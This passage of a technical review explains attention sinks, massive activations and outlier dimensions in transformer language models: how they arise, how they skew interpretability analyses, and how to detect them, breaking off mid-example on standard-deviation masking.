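# Outlier tokens and extreme activations as hidden confounders in research on model internals

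## What attention sinks and extreme activations are

In transformer language models, a massive activation is a single internal value hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one. An attention sink is a token (a unit of text such as a word or a full stop) that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. Both usually appear at the same few tokens, and in many models only at the first token of the text.

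Attention sinks and extreme activations matter to interpretability, the field that studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Its methods rely on averages, variances and similarities over thousands of tokens, and one vector a thousand times longer than its neighbours can determine the result by itself. Researchers therefore often exclude these tokens, but do not always report doing so.

### From text to attention weights

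A model splits its text into tokens, and many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front. Each token gets a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Because the blocks only add, a very large entry stays large until a later block adds a value that cancels it. The norm of a token's vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

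Before a block reads the residual stream, most current models rescale it with a step called RMSNorm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it as follows, leaving aside a learned scale factor:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here h is the vector, ‖h‖ its norm and d the number of entries. Whatever the norm was before, it is √d afterwards. Take a toy model with d = 4 and the text "Rain fell":

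| Token | Residual stream | Norm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | (1000, 2, −1, 1) | about 1,000 | (2.000, 0.004, −0.002, 0.002) |
| Rain | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 2 | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| fell | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1, −1, 1) |

The resulting BOS vector is no longer than the others, but nearly all of its length is in one coordinate, and the other three entries have shrunk to nearly zero.

An attention block contains many heads that work side by side. From the rescaled vectors, each head computes a query for the token it is updating, plus a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's width, gives each token a score s. The softmax function converts the scores into weights:

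weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The head multiplies each value by its weight and outputs the sum. Suppose the head in the toy model has width 4, "fell" has the query (8, 0, 0, 0), and each token's key equals its rescaled vector. The scores are then 8 for the BOS token, 4 for "Rain" and 4 for "fell", and the weights are 96.5%, 1.8% and 1.8%.

If all three scores drop by 12, to −4, −8 and −8, no token matches the query well, but the weights stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The weights are always positive and add up to one, so a head always has to attend to something. Without the BOS token, "Rain" and "fell" would get 50% each. The closest a head can come to doing nothing is to put its weight on a token with a small value vector, which keeps the head's output close to zero. First tokens have small value vectors. In *When Attention Sink Emerges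 in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has a far longer residual-stream vector than other tokens, but much shorter keys and values.

### Massive activations

The term "massive activations" comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Under their definition, which they call loose, an activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state, meaning the residual stream of all tokens at one layer. Very few activations meet this definition. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the about 40,000 entries in a hidden state do.

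| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

In each model, the extreme activations appear at the same coordinates whatever the text. The tokens they appear on vary more between models. GPT-2 follows the same token pattern as LLaMA2-13B, while Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 follow the same one as Mixtral. The extreme values appear abruptly after an early layer, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and fade in the last few layers. In LLaMA2-7B, they last from layer 2 to layer 30. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports fixed coordinates and extreme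 values on starting tokens and tokens with little meaning.

Almost any token produces massive activations when it is in the first position. Sun and colleagues (2026) placed every token in the vocabulary there in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens did so.

A token that carries massive activations has a vector with a very large norm, which makes it an outlier token. Some recent papers, including *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), call it a "spike token". In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tracked the norm of the BOS token through the layers of six models and saw it jump by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. In Gemma 7B, a similar disparity arises because all tokens start with high norms and those of the other tokens then fall.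 A token's norm relative to the rest of the text is therefore a more reliable sign of an outlier than its absolute norm.

Extreme activations still occur in newer designs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds them on the first token and the first full stop in models that combine softmax attention with linear attention, which takes less compute.

### Attention sinks

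Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted to run models on text of unlimited length. The obvious way to save memory is to store keys and values for only the most recent tokens, but Llama-2-13B then predicted text very poorly. On a book of 65,000 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the original first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60, which suggests that position matters much more than content.

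Their explanation is that softmax forces attention weights to sum to one, so attention must go somewhere even when no token merits it. Early tokens are convenient because every later token can see them. This fits the experiment but does not by itself explain why a sink should also have an extremely large vector.

To count sinks, Gu and colleagues take each head and compute the average weight that the positions in a text give to the first token. A head whose average exceeds a threshold ε, usually 0.3, counts as a sink head. The sink rate is the share of such heads in the whole model:

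sink rate = (heads with mean attention to the first token above ε) / (all heads)

For texts of 64 tokens, they suggest a threshold of ε = 0.3 and report sink rates of 77.0% for GPT2-XL, 92.5% for LLaMA2-7B, 97.5% for Mistral-7B and 99.0% for LLaMA3-8B. A sink rate is hard to interpret without its threshold and text length, because it tends to fall as texts get longer and a stricter threshold lowers it further. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) sets ε at 0.8 and reports 46.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 73.5% for the 70B version and 78.3% for the 405B version.

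The usual formula also covers only the first token, but *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) documents other sinks on full stops, colons and line breaks later in the text, particularly in the middle layers.

### Three phenomena, often confused

The word "outlier" refers to different things in different papers. If a hidden state is viewed as a grid with one row per token and one column per coordinate, an outlier token is an extreme row and an outlier dimension is an extreme column. An outlier dimension's entries may be large on a few rows or on nearly all of them.

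Coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B are extreme on one or two tokens, whereas the "outlier features" that Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) describe in *LLM.int8()* are extreme on many. A coordinate counts as an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of 6 on at least 6% of tokens and in at least 25% of layers. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they counted up to 150,000 outlier values per sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in at most seven coordinates. Using nearly the same criterion, Sun and colleagues (2024) found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were coordinates with massive activations.

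The last layer also has extreme columns. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined that layer in eight models and found that each had between 4 and 38 coordinates whose typical value ranks among the top 1% of all values. Massive activations have faded by that layer. Leaving the first token out of an analysis removes an extreme row, but it doesn't remove a column that is large across tokens.

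A token is a sink, by contrast, because of the attention it receives, and its vector can be fairly ordinary in size. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained several 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their normalisation step. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink rate of 46.0%. Adding an RMSNorm to the output of each block cut the largest activation to 520 but barely changed the sink rate, which was 44.7%. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that squashes each entry separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink rate to 61.0%.

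Massive activations can also occur without an attention sink. When Gu and colleagues fed Mistral-7B and two LLaMA models a single repeated token, every position carried massive activations, attention spread out among them, and the sink rate dropped to zero. Identifying both phenomena therefore requires measuring activation norms as well as examining attention maps.

### A short history

According to Barbero and colleagues, researchers had observed heads that attend mostly to uninformative tokens by 2019, under names such as "null attention" and "no-op". In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found extreme coordinates in BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. In its base version, coordinates 308 and 381 stood out on up to 95% of tokens, and disabling them nearly doubled the model's prediction loss. The same year, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021)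 showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that often just one to three "rogue dimensions" dominate the standard measures of similarity between vectors. Dettmers and colleagues found outlier features in 2022 while compressing large models to 8-bit numbers. Xiao and colleagues coined "attention sink" in 2023, and Sun and colleagues (2024) named massive activations and linked them to attention sinks. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a field that first exploited sinks, then explained them, and has lately turned to designing models without them.

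### The tools and the question

Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders are standard tools for studying the residual stream. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a fixed model. If it can tell French text from English, the activations contain that distinction in an easily readable form. A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream while the model runs, in order to shift its output. Researchers often compute it by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that reconstructs each activation vector from a few learned directions, called features, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something meaningful. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, allow 64 active features per token. The usual score for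 an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of activation variance that its reconstruction misses.

All of this relies on means and variances, which are sensitive to outlier tokens. In the toy model above, the mean norm of the three tokens is about 335, but it drops to 2 without the BOS token. Outliers have a similar effect in real models. A standard summary of a set of activations is the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which they vary most. Delisle and Tan find that PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% when they exclude the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still accounts for 99.7% after the same exclusion, so excluding the first position can work for one model and fail without warning in another.

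Extreme activations are part of the model's computation. When Sun and colleagues (2024) set just four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model lost its ability to predict text. These values also stay nearly constant across texts, so they carry little information about what a particular text says. Both facts matter when defining the target quantity, which is the quantity an analysis aims to estimate over a stated set of tokens (statisticians call it the estimand). Dropping the extreme tokens, capping their values or giving them less weight may improve the estimate of that quantity, or may change which quantity is being estimated. When a result differs with and without these tokens, it can therefore be unclear which version describes the model.

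## How extreme activations arise and what they do in the model

In the models researchers have traced, one or two early feed-forward blocks add the massive activations to the residual stream, and one or more late blocks cancel them. Sun and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account of this process, mainly for Llama and Qwen models. Other groups agree on the outline but not on what triggers the massive activations or what purpose they serve.

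### An early block amplifies one direction

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, or 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds the large values, and block 62 removes them. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 adds them, and blocks 70 and 72 remove them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between write to the same coordinates, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

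The jump comes from the way a modern feed-forward block multiplies two functions of its input:

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

Here x is the token's vector after RMSNorm, the three W's are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Sun and colleagues found that for outlier tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes its input very little. The block then multiplies two linear functions of x, so every output coordinate is quadratic in x. For the few coordinates that carry massive activations, a single direction s accounts for almost the whole result:

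outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)² = λₖ · d · cos²θ

The unit vector s is the trigger direction, θ is the angle between s and x, and λₖ is a gain that depends only on the weights. The factor d appears because RMSNorm gives x a length of √d. In Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096, so cos²θ averages 1/4,096 for a vector pointing in a random direction, and the output is about λₖ. The output is 4,096 times as large for a vector that points exactly along s.

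The affected coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction and differ only in their gains, so they rise together and keep nearly the same ratio to one another regardless of the text.

Very few weights produce this effect. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) identifies the five hidden units in Llama-3-8B's early feed-forward block that respond most strongly to the BOS token. The weights leading into these units make up 0.0005% of the model. Zeroing them raised mean perplexity on three text collections from 8.2 to 122.7, whereas keeping them and zeroing all the other weights in the same two matrices raised it to 21.0. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls such units "super neurons". In Llama-2-7B, unit 7890 responds strongly to the first token and passes its value on to a few coordinates, including 2533, one of the two where that model's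 massive activations appear.

A multiplying feed-forward block makes the jump abrupt, but massive activations can form without one. When Sun and colleagues trained models with other designs, the largest activations reached 688 with purely linear feed-forward blocks and 637 with attention blocks only, compared with 3,818 in the standard design. In both nonstandard designs, the activations built up over several layers instead of one.

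### Why the first token triggers it

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head and the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In trained models, this map turns the token's vector towards the trigger direction, which is why nearly every vocabulary item produces massive activations in the first position. The exceptions are mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings (the vectors with which tokens enter the model) have stayed close to their random starting values.

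Later tokens receive a weighted average of several value vectors, and averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, work this out for an idealised case in which all value vectors have length 1 and any two have an expected dot product of α². The attention output c then has the expected squared length

E‖c‖² = α² + (1 − α²) · Σ pᵢ²

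where pᵢ is the attention weight on token i. For the first token the sum is 1, and so is the length. With α² = 0.5 and equal weights on ten tokens, the squared length is 0.55 and the length about 0.74. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, Peng and colleagues measured an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at position index 64. This is a small difference, which the feed-forward blocks then amplify.

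The later blocks evidently respond to an unusual direction in a token's attention output, not just to its length. Averaging normally removes this direction. In Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues multiplied an ordinary token's attention output by a constant, and the token did not become a sink. It became a dominant sink when they multiplied only the output's deviation from the average value vector.

Experiments that isolate an ordinary token support this explanation. Li and colleagues blocked one token from attending to any earlier token, and that token became a sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*) forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in five models, using text without a BOS token. The table gives the sink rate at that position.

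| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Massive activations also appeared at position 16, again more weakly in Mistral. By contrast, giving the first token's key the position code of a random later position lowered the sink rate in Llama-2-7B only from 93.1% to 92.7%.

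Kiya and colleagues think the decisive condition for massive activations is an attention output that contains only one distinct value vector. This would also explain why massive activations appear at every position in a text that repeats one token. All the value vectors are the same, so averaging them changes nothing. When the researchers inserted a single different token near the start of such a text, the massive activations subsided at the positions after it. The result was consistent in three of the five models, but in Mistral and Pythia it depended on the choice of tokens.

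Sun and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for full stops and line breaks. RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale factor, and the embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the vector of scale factors. Their vectors are therefore unusually long after RMSNorm, and in many early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves, which leaves them almost as isolated as a first token. There is less evidence for this part of the account, and Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their own explanation covers sinks that arise naturally in the middle of a text.

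The BOS token can act as a second trigger. When Peng and colleagues removed it from Llama-3.1-8B's input, the sink rate fell only from 93.7% to 89.4%, with nearly all of the loss in the first two layers. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the same change cut the rate from 87.5% to 1.9%. They attribute the difference to Mistral's training with a sliding attention window, where the first token soon falls outside the window. Oh and colleagues found that without a BOS token, Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the first full stop. When they put a BOS token at the start, that full stop no longer had them. Adding or omitting the BOS token in an analysis script can therefore change which token is the outlier.

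### How a huge vector becomes a constant key

RMSNorm removes most of what distinguishes one outlier token from another. Take two of them with four coordinates each, and massive activations in the first two:

| Token | Residual stream | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1000, 500, 2, −1) | (1.789, 0.894, 0.004, −0.002) |
| B | (1200, 600, −3, 1) | (1.789, 0.894, −0.004, 0.001) |

The third and fourth coordinates might hold information about the two words, but after rescaling they are close to zero. Only the ratio of the first two remains, and it is the same for both tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between outlier tokens varies before the early feed-forward block and approaches 1 after it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same convergence between first tokens of different texts in Qwen3-4B. That model has no BOS token, so a shared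 embedding cannot be the reason.

A head computes keys from these rescaled vectors, so every outlier token gets nearly the same key. Sun and colleagues report that the keys of outlier tokens usually vary in only one or two dimensions of a head. The head's own weights determine whether it has a sink. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the outlier token gets the highest score in almost any text. In other heads, the queries match ordinary keys just as well, and attention varies with the content.

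Wide heads have more room to keep the fixed key apart from the rest. Among the 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained, those with a head width of 8 had a sink rate of 4.1%, compared with 46.0% at a width of 128. The models with narrow heads also predicted text less well, with a perplexity of 11.3 against 10.1.

### Models designed without them

Sun and colleagues also varied settings other than head width, changing one at a time from a standard Llama-style design trained on 100 billion tokens. They measured the sink rate with the usual threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens, but counted a sink at any position in the first half of the text.

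| Design | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: RMSNorm before each block (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm: second RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with QK norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Conditional gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Conditional gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
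| Unconditional gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich norm limits how much a single block can add to the residual stream. QK norm normalises the queries and keys instead of the head's input. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately, so one large entry can no longer shrink the others. All three designs greatly reduce the largest activation, but the sink rate remains substantial.

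A gate multiplies the attention output by a learned factor. Extreme activations and attention sinks nearly vanish when this factor depends on the token's current vector, but most of the sinks remain when it is the same for every input.

In the last row, with no training on short contexts, the sink rate fell by more than two thirds while the largest activation grew tenfold. Longer training had the opposite effect, and after 200 billion tokens the sink rate was 63.3% and the largest activation was 1,848.

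None of the designs in the table has a higher perplexity than the standard one, but perplexity is a coarse measure, and these models were trained on far less text than the original Llama models. Using models with about one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, Peng and colleagues compared gated attention with force-sink masking, which reserves a fixed set of coordinates for the first token and gives all other tokens the rest. Gating reduced the sink rate from 54.1% to 0.5%, while masking raised it to 71.3%. Both improved the average score on five multiple-choice tests from 52.3 to about 54.6. Removing sinks is therefore not why gated attention performs better, or at least not the only way to get the benefit. With five times as much training data, the advantage of gating shrank.

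Some released models already use such designs. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, shows weaker sinks than other models. The attention heads in OpenAI's GPT-OSS have a learned sink that is not part of the text, and the model's real tokens show neither sinks nor massive activations. Even without outlier tokens, GPT-OSS has outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of its residual stream that are large in every text. The paper calls this pattern a "residual sink".

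### Where the accounts of the mechanism differ

Shi and colleagues trace massive activations to one layer per model, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. Sun and colleagues usually find a single early block too, but in Qwen2.5 7B they find two, in the fourth and fifth layers. The papers also treat the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block differently. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues see the first token stand out already at this RMSNorm, because the token's largest entries coincide with the largest learned scale factors. Sun and colleagues fold these factors into the weight matrix that follows. This difference is mostly in how the computation is described, but it matters when recording activations, since the first token can look normal before the RMSNorm and unusual after it.

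*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* raises a more serious objection to the derivation by Sun and colleagues, which assumes that SiLU barely changes its input. If that assumption holds, the vectors before and after SiLU should have a cosine similarity and a length ratio close to 1. In Llama-2-7B the values are 0.97 and 0.81, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B they are 0.23 and 0.16. Of the six models in the study, only Llama-2-7B roughly meets the condition. Sun and colleagues did derive their formula for that model and note that others differ in detail.

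The paper proposes an alternative trigger for massive activations, a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894. For one random text, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. When the researchers fed the block random vectors, massive activations appeared if the largest entry was at coordinate 894, but not if it was at coordinate 0 or 1742. The coordinate's position differs between models, and in three of the six, its value has to be strongly negative.

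The two accounts have more in common than the objection suggests. If the trigger coordinate has a large value x, SiLU passes some hidden units and suppresses others, but the output still grows with x², so the amplifier is quadratic in both accounts. A trigger direction that points mostly along one coordinate is also nearly the same as a trigger coordinate. For Llama-2-7B, the paper also identifies hidden unit 7890, the super neuron of Li and colleagues, as one of two that dominate the output. The assumption about SiLU, however, does not carry over from Llama-2-7B to other models.

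The same study tested how much the sink depends on the massive activations. Setting coordinate 894 of the first token to a strongly negative value removed the massive activations, and the average attention to that token in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. Some of the remaining attention is unavoidable because the first few tokens of a text have few others to attend to.

A similar result arises in GPT-2 through a different mechanism. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and its queries include a learned bias that is the same for every token. The product of this bias with a token's key raises or lowers that token's attention score by the same amount for all later tokens. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position one into massive activations,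 and that the key weights map exactly these coordinates onto the bias. The paper tests this in the 124-million-parameter version by measuring how much attention the second half of a 40-token text gives to the first token.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Query bias set to zero | 25.1% |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 1.7% |
| Three key-weight columns at the massive coordinates set to zero | 36.7% |
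| Three random key-weight columns set to zero | 56.3% |

Position encoding is decisive here, although it made little difference in the experiments of Kiya and colleagues. Many newer models have no query bias or learned position vectors but still develop attention sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit produces sinks in all models, and that a fix for one architecture may fail in another.

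### What the values do for the model

The best-supported function of a sink, described in the previous section, is to let a head contribute almost nothing. The gating runs fit this well, because sinks nearly disappear once the model has another way to reduce a head's output for a particular input. Sun and colleagues add that sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction, which would explain why sinks became rare in models trained only on long contexts.

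A second proposal is that attention sinks and massive activations both limit mixing, the tendency of token vectors to become more alike as each attention layer averages them. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. When the researchers suppressed the massive activations entirely, they could restore the sinks by removing the sink token's value vector. This suggests that massive activations matter partly because they keep the sink's content out of other tokens. It also fits the finding of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that, in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, sinks and compressed middle-layer representations emerge together when the BOS token's norm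 becomes extreme.

Massive activations may also act as a fixed bias that later layers can use like a stored parameter. The main evidence is that they are stable across texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues also reported in 2024 that small GPT-2 models trained with explicit key and value biases did not develop them. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* describes a related use, in which one large coordinate makes RMSNorm scale down all the others.

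In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (2026) look to training for the reason massive activations arise. Gradients, which determine how each weight changes, concentrate at attention sinks, and they interpret massive activations as an adaptive response to this concentration. The algebra in Peng and colleagues' paper indicates how a large norm could help. A small change to a vector affects its direction after RMSNorm in inverse proportion to the vector's norm, so a token with a very large norm barely changes direction as the weights around it change.

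Researchers still disagree on whether models need massive activations. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested one version of the view that they are a by-product of the architecture, which is that they arise because the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and output. If so, a separate output stream should remove them, but it did not in models with 160 and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, the output stream developed an outlier coordinate that was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on average.

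Vemula takes this as evidence that the feature is functional, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dominant coordinate in the standard 290-million-parameter model was about as large on the first token as on the others (a ratio of 1.01). That makes it an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. QK norm brought the ratio down to 0.13 at a similar loss. Together with the 7-billion-parameter runs, this suggests that models don't need massive activations if their design allows for it from the start. However, a model already trained with them can depend on them, as the damage from zeroing five units in Llama-3-8B shows.

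Slightly weakening the influence of extreme activations can even help. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues masked 10% of the coordinates that the attention block reads, choosing those with large RMSNorm scale factors. Scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The gains are small, but they show that a trained model does not depend on the exact form of these activations.

Sun and colleagues call the joint appearance of sinks and massive activations an "architectural artifact", meaning a by-product of the design rather than a measurement error. The recorded value is correct. Specific weights produce it, the next layer uses it, and the same text yields it again. The usual reason for discarding an outlier in statistics, a failed instrument or a copying error, therefore does not apply. An analyst may still have good reason to leave out the first token, for instance when studying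 how the model represents the meaning of ordinary words.

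## Finding the outlier tokens and dimensions in a given model

Published lists of outlier tokens and coordinates do not reliably carry over to other models, or even to a second training run of the same design. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds. No two versions shared any of their three largest coordinates, and the position of the sink also varied between seeds. Within a trained model, however, the top three coordinates stayed the same across ten unrelated passages, so a modest sample of text is enough to find them. The measurement has to be repeated for every new model.

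### Measuring a new model

The first step is to record the norm of the residual stream for every token at every layer, over varied text. Variety matters because a short test sentence may not contain the token where the outlier appears, such as a line break or "of". Sun and colleagues (2024) used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* draws 100 inputs from each of five kinds of text: general prose, scientific writing, mathematics problems, code and multilingual text.

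Some activations in Gemma 3 models exceed the largest value float16 can hold (about 65,500) and become infinities, so *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) used 32-bit precision for these models.

Recording a single middle layer can miss extreme activations, especially in hybrid models, where they peak just before each full-attention layer and can fade in between. In one 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid with two full-attention layers out of 24, the level between the peaks averaged 18% of the peak height.

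The next step is to plot a histogram of the norms at each layer on a logarithmic scale, because on a linear scale one norm of 1,000 squeezes all the others into a single bar. On the log scale, outlier tokens form a separate cluster on the right, and the cutoff belongs in the gap between the clusters. McClendon and colleagues measure such a gap among the coordinates of the sink token by sorting their magnitudes and taking the largest ratio between neighbours, which they call isolation. In Pythia-410m, isolation grew from near 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. The same calculation works for token norms, where a value near 1 means that the norms form a continuum and any cutoff is arbitrary.

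Researchers can distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions by listing the largest activation values at each layer, along with the coordinate, token and position of each. No rule for dropping tokens will remove outlier dimensions.

The next step is to measure the sink rate at every position, not just the first. Averages for tokens near the end of a text are unreliable because very few later tokens can attend to them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) recommends reporting the worst layer as well as the mean. It cites a 15-billion-parameter model whose first token received 46.7% of all attention on average but 83% in one layer. The paper also computes the entropy of the attention weights, which is low whenever attention concentrates on a few tokens, so it can reveal a sink in an unexpected place.

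The last step is to repeat everything with and without the BOS token. Owen and colleagues did this for a wide range of models. The table shows some of their results, with perplexity measured on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Massive activations with BOS | Massive activations without BOS | Perplexity with BOS | Perplexity without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | yes | yes | 5.13 | 5.12 |
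| Gemma-7B | yes | no | 6.40 | 311 million |
| Gemma-2-2B | yes | no | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | yes | no | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-3-4B | yes | yes, but smaller | 6.88 | 8.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | yes | yes, but smaller | 5.49 | 14.35 |

The perplexities show that Gemma 2 no longer works properly when the BOS token is left out to get clean activations, so those activations are a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The main analysis should include the token, as in training, and a run without it should serve only as a diagnostic.

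### Five detection rules

| Rule | A token is an outlier if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | it comes first in the text | misses outliers later in the text |
| Fixed list | it is on a list, such as BOS, full stops and line breaks | misses ordinary words, and catches punctuation with a normal norm |
| Multiple of the median | its norm exceeds, say, 10 times the median norm at that layer | one multiple may not suit every layer |
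| Median absolute deviation | its norm is more than, say, 3 scaled deviations from the median | can catch ordinary tokens if most norms are nearly equal |
| Attention received | its average share of attention exceeds, say, 0.3 | depends on text length, and misses large vectors that attract little attention |

The fixed-position rule can fail when a batch contains texts of unequal length, because software may add padding on the left, so that position zero in the array holds padding instead of the first token. Delisle and Tan report that, for Gemma-2-2B with contexts of up to 512 tokens, dropping array position zero had no effect on the dominance of PC1, but dropping the tokenizer's special tokens removed most of it. Left padding probably explains this result.

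A cutoff set at a multiple of the median norm adapts to the model. A good cutoff can be halved or doubled without changing the result, which is easy to test. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm in Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed the same share of tokens, about 0.8%, or roughly one token per 128-token context. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs still removed 0.8%, but the highest removed almost nothing because the extreme values had started to shrink.

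Sun and colleagues apply a similar idea to single entries, defining a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and around 1,000 times the median. The fixed minimum of 100 is too high for some small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. The ratio can also mislead when the median changes. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a largest activation of 1,416 and a median of 0.8, a ratio of about 1,800. Adding learned key and value biases raised the largest activation to 1,512, but the median rose to 3.1, so the ratio fell to about 490. Under a strict reading of the definition, the model no longer had massive activations, even though its largest activation had grown. Owen and colleagues rightly count the attempt to remove them as a failure. Reporting the maximum and the median separately avoids this problem.

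Thresholds for attention need the same care. Su and colleagues describe a rule that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average by some factor, which can be as high as 1,000. In each head, the attention weights from each token sum to 1, so in a text of T tokens the average total received is also 1, and no token can receive more than T. If the totals are plain sums, a factor of 1,000 therefore cannot detect a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

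### Why the standard deviation hides outliers

A common rule for outliers in other fields is to look for values more than three standard deviations from the mean. It works badly here because an extreme value inflates both the mean and the standard deviation. Statisticians call this masking. Suppose a 10-token prompt has these norms:

1000, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12

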